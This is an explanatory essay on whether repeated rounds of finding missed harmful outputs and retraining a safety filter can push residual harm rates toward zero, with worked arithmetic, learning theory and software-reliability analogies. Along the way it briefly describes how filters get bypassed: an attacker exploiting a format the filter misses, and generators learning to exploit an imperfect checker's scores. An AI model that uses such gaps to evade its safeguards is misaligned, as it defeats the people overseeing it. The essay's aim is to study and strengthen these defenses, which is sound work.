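# Can repeated rounds of finding failures and retraining a filter push rare harmful AI outputs toward zero?

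## The loop of finding failures, retraining the filter and resampling

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by drawing each next piece of text at random from a set of probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and occasionally one is harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon or code with a security hole. Many developers put a second program, a filter, between the model and the user to block such answers. Developers collect and label the harmful answers that get past the filter, retrain the filter on them, and generate new answers with the retrained filter in place. They repeat this procedure, hoping that the rate of harmful answers drops each time.

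How far the rate of harmful outputs can drop already affects what companies release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, on the company's recent decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters of this type. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that nobody can reduce AI risk in general "to precisely zero" but holds that the right choices can make it very small. To apply that standard to a filter, developers need to put a number on "very small".

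### The parts and the steps

The generator is the model whose outputs need checking. The filter is a classifier, meaning a model that sorts its inputs into categories. It takes an output, often with the prompt that led to it, scores how likely the output is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The filter's false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it blocks. A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful outputs through but blocks more harmless ones. Over-blocking, the refusal or filtering of harmless material, is the usual reason developers don't make the filter as strict as they can.

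Some developers set a filter's threshold according to how many refusals they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For several of these, they set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. These are shares of all traffic, but if nearly all traffic is harmless, they are close to the false positive rate. The false negative rate has to be measured separately.

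For one design the cost of strictness has an exact bound. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) instead of waiting for a finished output. At each step their filter estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe, and it rules out any next token that would bring the estimate below a threshold c. If the estimates are exactly right, the filter interferes with at most this fraction of the responses that would have been safe anyway:

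α(c) = c/(1 − c) × E[(1 − s)/s]

Here s is the generator's probability of a safe response to a given prompt, and E is an average over the prompts that produced those safe responses. If a generator is safe 99% of the time on every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 1% of its safe responses, and a threshold of 0.9 at most about 9%. The bound can fail when estimates are not exactly right, and real estimates never are, so Einbinder and colleagues also give a procedure for setting c on a held-out set of safe responses.

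A grader, either a person or a model, decides which outputs count as harmful, and these verdicts serve as the filter's training labels. The grader can't check every output, because careful checking costs too much. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which reports the best-known test of the loop, a project at the research group Redwood Research, assumes a developer who could pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs in training but not hundreds of millions in deployment. The graders in that project were contractors. Cunningham and colleagues instead used language models, which drew up a marking scheme for each question and counted a response as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of a response from an unprotected model.

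The loop can be no better than its grader. If the grader marks a harmful output as harmless, that output never enters the training set as a failure or counts toward any measured failure rate. Some harmful outputs may be impossible for any grader to detect. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that secret messages inside ordinary-looking images and weaknesses planted in long programs can provably escape inspection. Their proposal compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output, without inspecting the output itself, and tends to withhold it if too few of the models were likely to produce it.

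In each round, or pass of the loop, the developer gathers outputs that the current filter accepts, either by running the generator on ordinary prompts or by asking people to hunt for harmful outputs that the filter misses. The grader labels them. The developer adds the missed failures to the training data, retrains the filter on the enlarged set, and chooses a new threshold, since retraining shifts the scores. The new filter then screens the generator's outputs. Whenever it rejects one, the system draws new outputs for the same prompt until the filter accepts one, which is called resampling or rejection sampling.

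The loop has a chance of working only because failures come in groups. A failure mode is a group of harmful outputs that the filter misses for the same reason and that one fix would catch. For example, a filter trained mostly on English text might miss dangerous instructions in Welsh that it would catch in English. Retraining it on a few dozen labelled Welsh examples could then let it catch thousands of outputs that nobody has seen yet.

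### Changing the filter or changing the generator

These steps leave the generator unchanged, but developers also train it to produce fewer harmful outputs, typically by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or on human preferences. According to Einbinder and colleagues, fine-tuning is expensive, can reduce a model's general abilities or undo earlier safety training, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. A filter doesn't affect the generator's abilities, but it requires extra computation for every output. Cunningham and colleagues report that the earlier generation of Anthropic's filters added 23% to the computing cost. Generating drafts that the filter then rejects adds further to that cost.

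A developer can also combine the two by using the filter's scores as a reward when training the generator, so that most first drafts pass and the system rarely has to redraw. But the generator may then learn to produce whatever scores well, including harmful outputs that the filter scores well by mistake. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the plain form of the loop, only the filter changes from round to round, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

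### The residual rate

The residual rate is the share of outputs delivered after filtering that are harmful. Three quantities determine it. Let p be the generator's harmful rate, f the filter's false negative rate and a its false positive rate. A single draw is harmful and gets through with probability p·f. It is harmless and gets through with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). The filter therefore accepts a draw with probability

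A = p·f + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If it rejects the draw, the system tries again with the same odds. The chance of ending up with a harmful output is p·f on the first try, (1 − A)·p·f on the second, (1 − A)²·p·f on the third, and so on. That series adds up to p·f/A, so the residual rate is

r = p·f / (p·f + (1 − p)(1 − a))

In a hypothetical system, 1% of the generator's outputs are harmful, and the filter misses 1% of those and blocks 5% of harmless outputs. Then p·f is 0.0001, (1 − p)(1 − a) is 0.9405, and r is about 0.000106, which is 1 harmful output in 9,400, or roughly 1,060 in ten million. The filter accepts 94% of drafts, so the system needs an average of only 1.06 drafts for each output it delivers.

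Now suppose that each round of the loop halves the false negative rate and changes nothing else.

| Rounds completed | False negative rate | Residual rate | Harmful outputs per ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 9,400 | 1,060 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 in 18,800 | 530 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1 in 37,600 | 270 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 1 in 75,200 | 130 |

When p is small, r is nearly proportional to f, so halving f roughly halves r. The first round prevents about 530 harmful outputs in every ten million, and the third prevents only about 130. After ten halvings, about one in ten million would remain. Repeated halving never brings r to zero, because r is zero only if p or f is zero.

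Halving p would have lowered the residual rate as much as halving f, so gains from training the generator multiply with gains from the filter, provided the new generator's failures are no harder for the filter to catch. The false positive rate matters much less. If a rose from 5% to 25% and f stayed at 1%, the residual rate would get slightly worse, at 1 in 7,400, because the filter would discard more harmless outputs and harmful ones would make up a larger share of what remained. But a stricter threshold also lowers f, and here f would need to fall by only about a fifth to make up the difference. Greater strictness nearly always lowers the residual rate, but it is limited by how many refusals and poorer answers users will tolerate.

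### Prompts on which nearly every draw is harmful

The formula wrongly assumes that p is the same for every prompt. In practice, most requests almost never lead to harm, but a few almost always do, such as a request to continue a story at the moment a sword comes down.

On a prompt where 99% of the generator's outputs are harmful, the probability that a draw is harmful and passes the same filter is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The probability that it is harmless and passes is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The filter therefore rejects 98% of draws, and the system needs about 52 draws on average to get an output that passes. That output is harmful 51% of the time, even though the filter catches 99% of harmful outputs, because resampling gives the generator repeated chances to produce a harmful output that the filter misses.

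The remedy is to cap the number of draws and refuse if none passes. If a single draw passes with probability Z, a system that stops after R draws refuses with probability (1 − Z)^R. Kalai and colleagues give this formula for their own sampler, but it holds for any such scheme. The chance of delivering something harmful is at most R times the chance that a single draw is both harmful and accepted. On the bad prompt, different caps give the following results.

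| Draws allowed | Harmful output delivered | Harmless output delivered | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| 20 | 17% | 16% | 68% |
| 100 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| No limit | 51% | 49% | 0% |

A low cap on draws has almost no effect on ordinary prompts. On a prompt with p at 1%, five rejections in a row would happen less than once in a million requests if the rejections were independent. Often they aren't, because a filter that blocks one harmless answer about household chemicals will probably block the next one too. For the same reason, over-blocking tends to affect the same people repeatedly. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their system 100 draws before it output nothing. With the invented filter's numbers, a cap that high would mostly save computing time and do little to reduce harm.

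Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in computer programming, where the filter was a small set of automatic tests and the grader a much more thorough set. (They call a faulty program that passes the tests a false positive, but in the terms used here it is a false negative.) They drew 200 programs per task from each model, awarded a point for delivering a correct program, and subtracted a penalty for delivering a faulty one. The share of delivered programs that were faulty grew as more attempts were allowed. Easy tasks got a correct program within a few attempts, so the long runs of redrawing happened on hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even ignoring computing time. The share of faulty programs rose steeply for some models and gradually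 for others, and the researchers could not explain why. Programming tests are very different from harm filters, but the mechanism depends only on an imperfect checker and tasks of unequal difficulty.

When some prompts are bad, using the generator's average harmful rate can also underestimate the residual rate. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 is bad and the other 99 never lead to harm. The generator's overall harmful rate is still about 1%, so putting that average into the formula again gives about 1 in 9,500. With unlimited resampling, the true figure is 1% of 51%, or about 1 in 200, which is nearly fifty times worse. The average is right only for a system that draws once and refuses if the filter rejects the output. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by drawing 100 more outputs on each test prompt to estimate how often the filter accepted one, then weighting the prompt by the inverse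 of that acceptance rate. A prompt on which 2% of draws pass therefore counts fifty times as much as one on which every draw passes.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

The residual rate so far has been the average-case rate, meaning the rate on prompts that users ordinarily send. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is how hard it is for an attacker to find a failure. An attacker chooses the prompt, and therefore p and f, and can keep trying. Suppose the filter misses everything written in an odd format that appears in one in a billion ordinary requests. This adds at most one in a billion to the average-case rate, which is too little to notice, but an attacker who knows the format can get past the filter every time.

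Average-case and worst-case performance are measured in different units. Ziegler and colleagues proposed judging a filter's worst case by its failure rate on examples that people wrote to fool it, and by how long people need to find a new one. Cunningham and colleagues counted serious successes per thousand attempts by hired attackers and recorded the hours each success took, and they assume that "no defenses are perfectly robust". A loop that collects its failures from ordinary traffic could greatly reduce the average-case failure rate while leaving the filter about as easy to attack as before. If the loop learns only from attacks, the filter could become harder to attack with little change in its average-case rate.

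For many products the average-case rate is what matters, and 130 rude replies in ten million would be acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in what they call high-stakes settings, where a system can take actions with catastrophic results and the goal is to avoid even one such failure in deployment. This can happen without an attacker, because a rare enough failure may never come up in training. A system with a residual failure rate of 1 in ten million that delivers ten million outputs has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a rate of about 1 in a billion, about 13,000 times lower than the rate in the last row of the halving table.

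Whether the loop can get anywhere near such a rate depends on things the formula doesn't specify. The halving was a made-up figure, and a real round might cut the false negative rate by far more or hardly at all. Failures also get harder to find as the loop succeeds. At a rate of 1 in 9,400, a grader who reads delivered outputs at random has to read about 9,400 on average to find one failure, and after one halving about 18,800. Retraining could also have side effects, such as more over-blocking or failure modes that the old filter didn't have. It also isn't obvious how to tell whether the loop has worked, because a test that finds no failures is consistent both with a rate of zero and with a rate slightly too low for a test of that size to detect. Developers can test more outputs or use methods such as importance sampling, which estimates a rare event's probability by sampling where the event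 is common and reweighting the results.

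## What theory predicts about repeated rounds

Halving the false negative rate in every round is a case of geometric decay. If each round removes the same share d of the remaining failures, a share (1 − d)^m is left after m rounds. Cutting the failures to a thousandth takes ten rounds if d is 50% and 66 rounds if d is 10%. If d stays constant, a developer can reach any rate above zero, and each further tenfold reduction takes the same number of rounds. But the early rounds presumably remove the failures that are easiest to find, so there is no obvious reason for d to stay constant.

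### A fixed share removed in every round

In one proposal, a developer trains a model on a filtered collection of documents, uses that model to filter the collection again, trains a new model on what is left, and repeats. If the filter's quality stays constant, each pass removes the same share of the remaining harmful documents, so harmful content decays geometrically. The proposal also includes a theorem that the process converges to a collection that the model trained on it would not filter further.

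The theorem guarantees that the collection becomes stable, but not that it becomes harmless. If each pass only deletes documents, the process must eventually settle, because a finite collection can't shrink forever. It settles when the model finds nothing more to remove. That could be because no harmful documents are left, or because the model learned from the harmful documents to treat them as normal. Suppose a thousand documents describe a dangerous home remedy as routine first aid. A model trained on them may well fail to flag them, and so may every later model. The filter would then remove none of the remaining harm, so its quality would not have stayed constant and the geometric decay would have stopped. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, and it ends with a request for tests by researchers who can train models from scratch.

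The output-filtering loop has an advantage here because a grader supplies new labels in every round. Without them, repetition would achieve little, since the filter would miss the same outputs again.

### A cap on the total number of mistakes

Another optimistic argument comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner classifies examples one at a time and sees the right answer after each. In the 1980s the computer scientist Nick Littlestone studied how many mistakes such a learner makes in total, including when an adversary picks the examples.

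The simplest result limits the total number of mistakes a learner can make. Suppose there are H candidate filters and one of them is perfect. The learner classifies each output by a majority vote of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining candidates. It never discards the perfect filter, so it can make at most log₂ H mistakes. With a million candidates, that is 19 mistakes. This limit holds regardless of how rare the failures are or what order they come in.

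The cap is much weaker for real filters. A neural network whose parameters take up a billion bits is one of up to 2 to the power of a billion candidates, so the cap is a billion mistakes. Littlestone also worked out the best possible cap for any class of candidates, and some simple classes have no finite cap. For instance, if outputs are harmful whenever some real-valued quantity exceeds an unknown cutoff, an adversary can force a mistake every time by choosing a value between the highest known harmless one and the lowest known harmful one.

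The argument also depends on three conditions that the loop may not meet: one of the candidate filters is perfect, every label is correct, and the learner is told about every mistake. Graders see only a sample of the outputs, and the filter can't learn from a failure that nobody notices. The cap also doesn't limit when mistakes happen. A learner with a cap of 20 could make 19 mistakes in the first week and the last one ten years later. The cap does limit the average rate. With a cap of M mistakes, the average rate over n outputs is at most M/n, so ten times as many outputs makes that limit a tenth as high.

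### When single failures are cheap

If no single mistake matters much, a limit on the average may be all that a developer needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, builds on this idea in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer then doesn't have to anticipate strange inputs. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it recovers once the developer retrains it on the new cases. Because each mistake does little harm, the total harm from these periods is small.

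Christiano's formal goal is that over T decisions the system should lose no more, compared with an ideal one, than some constant times

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on what happened. Dividing by T, the number of decisions, gives the average loss per decision, which is proportional to ρk/√T. This average shrinks toward zero slowly, since cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many decisions.

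Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbors. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold if the comparison is with the best model that training can find, and considers the known experiments broadly consistent with this. Christiano also assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value, which for a filter would mean a perfect grader, and warns that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate in thousands of small steps if people couldn't understand what each step did.

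The argument stops working when ρ is large. If one decision can destroy everything of value, the permitted loss is larger than the total at stake, so even losing everything would satisfy the bound. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), nearly all of learning theory also assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, because most algorithms learn by trying everything and seeing what works. In the paper's alternative, the system can ask a supervisor for help before it acts. Rude replies are low-stakes in Christiano's sense, but working instructions for a weapon probably aren't. Daniel Ziegler, first author on the Redwood Research study, also starts from Christiano's division between low stakes and catastrophes when he explains the purpose of filtering and resampling in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*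 (AXRP, 2022).

### Searching for failures before they happen

When a single failure is unacceptable, developers have to find it before deployment. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes an idealized way to do this. Before each use, the developer searches through every possible situation and uses an oracle, in effect a perfect grader, to check whether the system's behavior would be catastrophic. If the search finds a catastrophe, the developer adds it to the training data with a bad score and starts again. The number of restarts is limited, mainly by how long the system takes to learn a policy that never causes a catastrophe. This limit is close to a mistake bound, except that all the mistakes happen during the search, before the system is used. It also needs a similar assumption, that some policy avoids catastrophe in every situation.

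The search is difficult because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words. Christiano suggested replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second system rewarded for finding catastrophes. If the adversary fails N times in a row, the first system goes ahead. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and doubted that it could work on its own.

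One of those problems gets worse as the loop succeeds. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that once catastrophic behavior is rare enough, a red team (people or programs that search for failures) may be unable to find any examples, which leaves nothing to retrain on. Users may still find failures, especially if they put more resources into searching than the red team did. The speed of the loop therefore depends on how often its searches find failures that earlier rounds haven't fixed.

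### Common and rare failure modes

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the failures fall into separate failure modes, and a random output belongs to mode i with probability q_i. Graders examine outputs one after another. Whenever they see a failure, the developer fixes its whole mode at once and affects nothing else. A mode escapes notice in n outputs with probability (1 − q_i)^n, and if it escapes it goes on contributing q_i to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after n outputs is therefore

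R(n) = Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^n

where the sum runs over all the modes.

How fast R(n) falls depends almost entirely on how the q_i are spread out. Suppose system A has 100 failure modes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its failure rate starts at 1%. Suppose system B has four groups of failure modes: 10 at 1 in 1,000, 100 at 1 in 10,000, 1,000 at 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 at 1 in a million. Each group adds one percentage point to B's failure rate, so B starts at 4%.

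| Outputs examined | Expected failure rate, system A | Expected failure rate, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.90% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.37% |
| 10,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00005% |

System A's failure rate falls sharply by the time the graders have examined 100,000 outputs. The tiny figure in that row is an average. In about 995 cases out of 1,000, no failure mode is left. In the others, one usually remains and still causes one failure per 10,000 outputs.

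In system B, each tenfold increase in effort removes roughly one group, or one percentage point. After grading n outputs, the graders have probably caught the modes much more common than 1 in n and have caught few of the much rarer ones. The sharp drop in the last row occurs only because I included no modes rarer than 1 in a million.

 A fifth group, with 100,000 modes at 1 in ten million, would leave the rate at 0.37% even there.

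The failure rate decays exactly geometrically in system A but not in system B. Suppose that each round examines 10,000 outputs. In system A, every round removes 63% of the remaining failure rate. In system B, the first round removes 43% of the remaining rate, the eleventh 3.5% and the hundred-and-first 1%. A developer who extrapolated from only the first few rounds of system B would be far too optimistic.

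Researchers who study repeated attempts at a problem have worked out the general rule. A language model that solves a given problem with probability p on each try fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially. Averaged over many problems, however, the failure rate often falls only as a power of n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens if and only if the distribution of p itself follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains a short derivation: if the density of p near zero is c × p^(b − 1), then for large n the average of (1 − p)^n is approximately

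c × Γ(b) × n^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b.

The same integral describes the loop. If the share of the original failures that come from modes rarer than q is proportional to q^b when q is small, then R(n) falls as n^(−b). Reducing the failure rate tenfold then takes ten times as many outputs if b is 1, a hundred times as many if b is one half, and ten thousand times as many if b is one quarter. System B's failure rate falls more slowly than in any of these cases until its groups run out, because every group contributes equally however rare its modes are.

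### The same problem in software testing

The theoretical work contains no measurement of b for harmful outputs, but software engineers have spent decades on an almost identical problem. They test a program, fix each fault that causes a failure, and want to know how reliable the program has become.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, proved a bound that doesn't depend on how the fault rates are distributed. If a program starts with N faults, then after a period of use t its average failure rate is at most

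N / (e × t)

where e is about 2.718. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derives the version for separate tests. The probability that a fault with failure probability λ survives n tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)^n. This is small if λ is large, because testing has almost certainly exposed the fault, and also if λ is small, because the fault rarely does anything. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at λ = 1/(n + 1). Substituting that value gives

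(1/n) × (n/(n + 1))^(n + 1)

which is always less than 1/(e × n). In the worst case no two faults ever cause the same failure, so the bounds for the N faults add up to N/(e × n).

For system B, which has 11,110 modes, the bound after a million outputs is 0.41%, just above the 0.37% in the table. For system A after 100,000 outputs, it is 0.037%, which is hundreds of times too high. The bound is close to the truth when most of the remaining modes have the worst possible probability, about 1 in n. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming that fault rates follow a roughly log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. They argue that such distributions arise naturally from the structure of programs, but it isn't clear whether this reasoning applies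 to a neural network.

N/(e × t) is useful because an engineer can calculate it on the day of release, given an estimate of N. Developers of filters have no good estimate of N, but even under the most favorable guess, a single failure mode of unknown probability, guaranteeing an expected rate below 1 in a billion would take about 370 million examined outputs. With 100 modes it would take 37 billion.

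Even when the expected failure rate is low, the chance of at least one failure can be high, because deployment usually lasts much longer than testing. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends their theory to the probability of surviving a further period. For a single fault, the worst case can be calculated directly. If use lasts as long as the test, the fault has at most a 25% chance of going undetected in the test and then causing a failure in use. If use lasts a hundred times as long as the test, the maximum is about 95%.

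### How quickly real programs improved

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, independently derived a similar bound by a different route. If each failure leads to one fix, the number of bugs removed by time t is the failure rate added up to that point. The failure rate only falls, so this total is at least t times the rate at time t. The total also can't exceed the number of bugs the program started with, so the rate at time t is at most that number divided by t.

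They argue that large programs usually do about as badly as such a bound allows, with a failure rate close to a constant divided by t over a wide range. Testing soon eliminates easily triggered bugs, and extremely rare bugs almost never matter. They expect roughly equal numbers of bugs in each tenfold range of failure rates between these extremes, which produces the 1/t decay. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

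The main evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Brady and colleagues credit Adams with the first measurement of 1/t decay. They find that the rarer bugs in the data fit their predicted distribution, but the number of more common bugs rises more steeply than predicted as their rate falls. Under their formula, that steeper distribution would make the failure rate fall only as 1/√t. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault hardly matters to one customer, but it would appear about once a year across 5,000 machines. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, cautions that Adams's data set is tiny, though it remains one of the few public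 ones that record how much people used the software.

Littlewood and Strigini also analyze the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. The estimated failure rate therefore fell roughly as 1/√t, which is slower than 1/t. By the end, the engineers had tested the program for 70 times as long as they could expect it to run before failing again. These figures come from one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

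An experiment described in *Software reliability* helps to reconcile these results with geometric decay. The experimenters ran a program repeatedly on random inputs and found that the logarithm of its failure rate fell almost in a straight line with the number of errors corrected, so each fix removed a roughly constant share of the remaining failure rate. But each fix took longer to reach than the last. Suppose that every fix halves the rate, and that the first failure takes 100 outputs to find. The next ones take about 200, 400 and 800. After ten fixes, the graders have examined about 102,000 outputs, and the failure rate is about 1 in 102,000. So a failure rate that falls geometrically with the number of fixes falls only as 1/n with the number of outputs examined. If "a round" means a fixed number of fixes, the optimistic formula can be right, but the number of outputs the graders must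 examine in each round grows without limit.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A developer can tell, at least roughly, which kind of system they have by applying Good–Turing estimation to the failures in a single batch. The method estimates the total probability of everything a sample has missed. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague, published it in 1953.

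A developer can estimate the failure rate that would remain if they fixed every mode in a batch of n outputs. They examine the outputs without changing the filter, sort the failures into modes, count the modes that appear exactly once, and divide by n. This works because the probability that mode i appears exactly once in a batch of n + 1 outputs is (n + 1) × q_i × (1 − q_i)^n. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by n + 1 gives Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^n, which is R(n). This holds for any spread of the q_i.

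A batch of 100,000 outputs is enough to distinguish the two hypothetical systems. System A produces about 1,000 failures from 100 modes, nearly all of which appear several times. Usually no mode appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. System B produces about 4,000 failures from about 1,700 modes, of which about 1,270 appear only once, so the estimate is 1.27%, in line with the table. A developer who saw this would know that fixing all 1,700 modes would still leave nearly a third of the original failure rate.

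Good–Turing estimation can also show whether the fixes work. If the developer expects a rate of 1.27% after retraining and then measures 1.8% on new outputs, some fixes have probably failed or created new failures. If the measured rate is well below 1.27%, retraining has probably helped with failure modes that nobody had seen.

The method's estimate depends on how someone sorts failures into modes. Two failures belong to the same mode if one fix would catch both, which is hard to judge in advance. The estimate will be too high if the sorting is too fine and too low if it is too coarse. The estimate is crude at very low rates. Even if no mode appears exactly once in 100,000 outputs, the remaining rate could still be 1 in 100,000. It also covers only failures that the grader can recognize, on inputs like those in the batch.

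### What keeps the rate above zero

In the failure-mode model, the failure rate always tends to zero, though possibly slowly, because the model assumes that fixes always work, labels are always right, the filter can learn any distinction, and the inputs never change. Without these assumptions, the rate can level off above zero, but some imperfections still allow it to tend to zero.

A fix that sometimes fails at random only causes delay. Brady and colleagues mention a suggested correction in which 85% of fixes succeed. The other modes stay in place until they cause another failure and get another attempt, so reaching a given rate takes about 18% more outputs. Fixes that create new failures are more serious. If each round removes a share d of the failure rate but adds new failures at a rate δ, the rate levels off at

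δ / d

With d at 50% and δ at 1 in a million, the floor is 2 in a million. If d is only 1%, as in the later rounds of system B, the same δ gives a floor of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini note that the damage from one bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing it fail. Bishop is more optimistic. Fixes that introduce faults can make the failure rate follow a saw-tooth pattern, but the bound should still hold over periods longer than the fluctuations.

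Labelling errors work much the same way. If a grader misses harmful outputs at random, it will probably catch the same mode later, when it comes up again. If the grader consistently fails to recognize certain modes, the loop never fixes them. If this is true of 1% of the modes in each group of system B, the true failure rate never drops below 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, even though the measured rate goes to zero.

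The filter itself may be too weak to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, however many examples it gets. A small model may not be able to represent a complicated boundary, so that training it to catch one failure mode makes it miss another it used to catch. Sometimes the filter lacks the necessary information. The same paragraph about drug doses could be harmless in reply to a nurse and harmful in reply to someone planning a poisoning, and a filter that sees only the paragraph has to get one of these cases wrong. In such cases, any tolerable false positive rate comes with a minimum false negative rate. If 1% of the generator's outputs are harmful, and the best possible filter misses 1 in 10,000 of them while blocking 5% of harmless outputs, the residual rate can't go below about 1 in 940,000.

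More resampling doesn't remove this floor because, as Stroebl and colleagues show, it can't make an imperfect checker less likely to accept a bad output. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one depends on both the checker's trade-off between its two kinds of error and the generator's coverage, which is roughly how readily it produces good outputs. The loop improves only the checker, so a better generator can lower the floor when further rounds of retraining can't.

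Changes in the inputs can undo progress even if the filter stays the same. Bishop works through a small program with two branches of equal length. If engineers send 99% of test runs down one branch, and users then split evenly between the two, the bound on the failure rate becomes 17 times as high. If the test runs were evenly split, the bound doesn't change. Brady and colleagues describe a similar effect from their own experience. When a debugging team reaches the point of diminishing returns and hands the program to another tester, the new tester quickly finds several important bugs. This is a reason to test a filter on rare languages and topics more heavily than their share of traffic would suggest.

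If new kinds of input keep arriving, the rate has a floor that is easy to calculate. Suppose that new failure modes appear at a rate of v per output, that each lasts until someone fixes it, and that graders check a share s of all outputs. On average, a mode causes 1/s failures before a grader sees one, so in the long run the failure rate is

v / s

If 10 new failure modes appear in every 100 million outputs and graders check 1 output in 1,000, the failure rate settles at 1 in 10,000, no matter how good the filter was at the start. Checking every output after delivery would lower the rate to 1 in 10 million, but no further, because each new mode would still cause one failure before anyone knew to fix it.

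## The cost of finding and labelling rarer failures

When a share r of delivered outputs is harmful, a grader who reads outputs at random needs about 1/r labels to find one failure. Suppose that every round needs 100 failures to retrain on and halves the rate. Starting from a rate of 1 in 1,000, the first round takes 100,000 labels, the next takes 200,000, and the tenth takes 51 million. After ten rounds the rate is just under 1 in a million, and the total number of labels is

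100 × (1/r_end − 1/r_start) ≈ 102 million

Each round costs slightly more than all the earlier rounds put together.

The calculation assumes that each batch of 100 failures halves the failure rate. If each batch cut the rate by only 10%, reaching the target would take 66 rounds and about 940 million labels. With a 90% cut, it would take three rounds and about 11 million. As long as each batch cuts the rate by the same share, reaching a final rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many labels. System B's slow progress in the previous section suggests that later batches will remove a smaller share than early ones, which would make the number of labels grow even faster. The calculation also assumes that graders make no mistakes, that retraining breaks nothing, and that the filter learns nothing from the harmless outputs graders read.

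### Human and model labels

Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who build filters for offensive advertisements at Google, list the rarity of offensive content and the high cost of human labelling among their main obstacles. Labelling with a model is much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared crowdworkers with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at labelling German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The crowdworkers cost 8.3 cents per label, and GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. Professional reviewers cost $974 for 1,500 videos, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost $28.

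| Grader and material | Price per label | Price of 102 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, short comments | $0.083 | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.2, short comments | $0.001 | $110,000 |
| Professional reviewers, videos | $0.65 | $66 million |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, videos | $0.02 | $1.9 million |

At GPT-5.2's price, many companies could afford to reach 1 in a million. Reaching 1 in a billion would take a thousand times as many labels, which would cost about $110 million, on top of the cost of generating 100 billion outputs.

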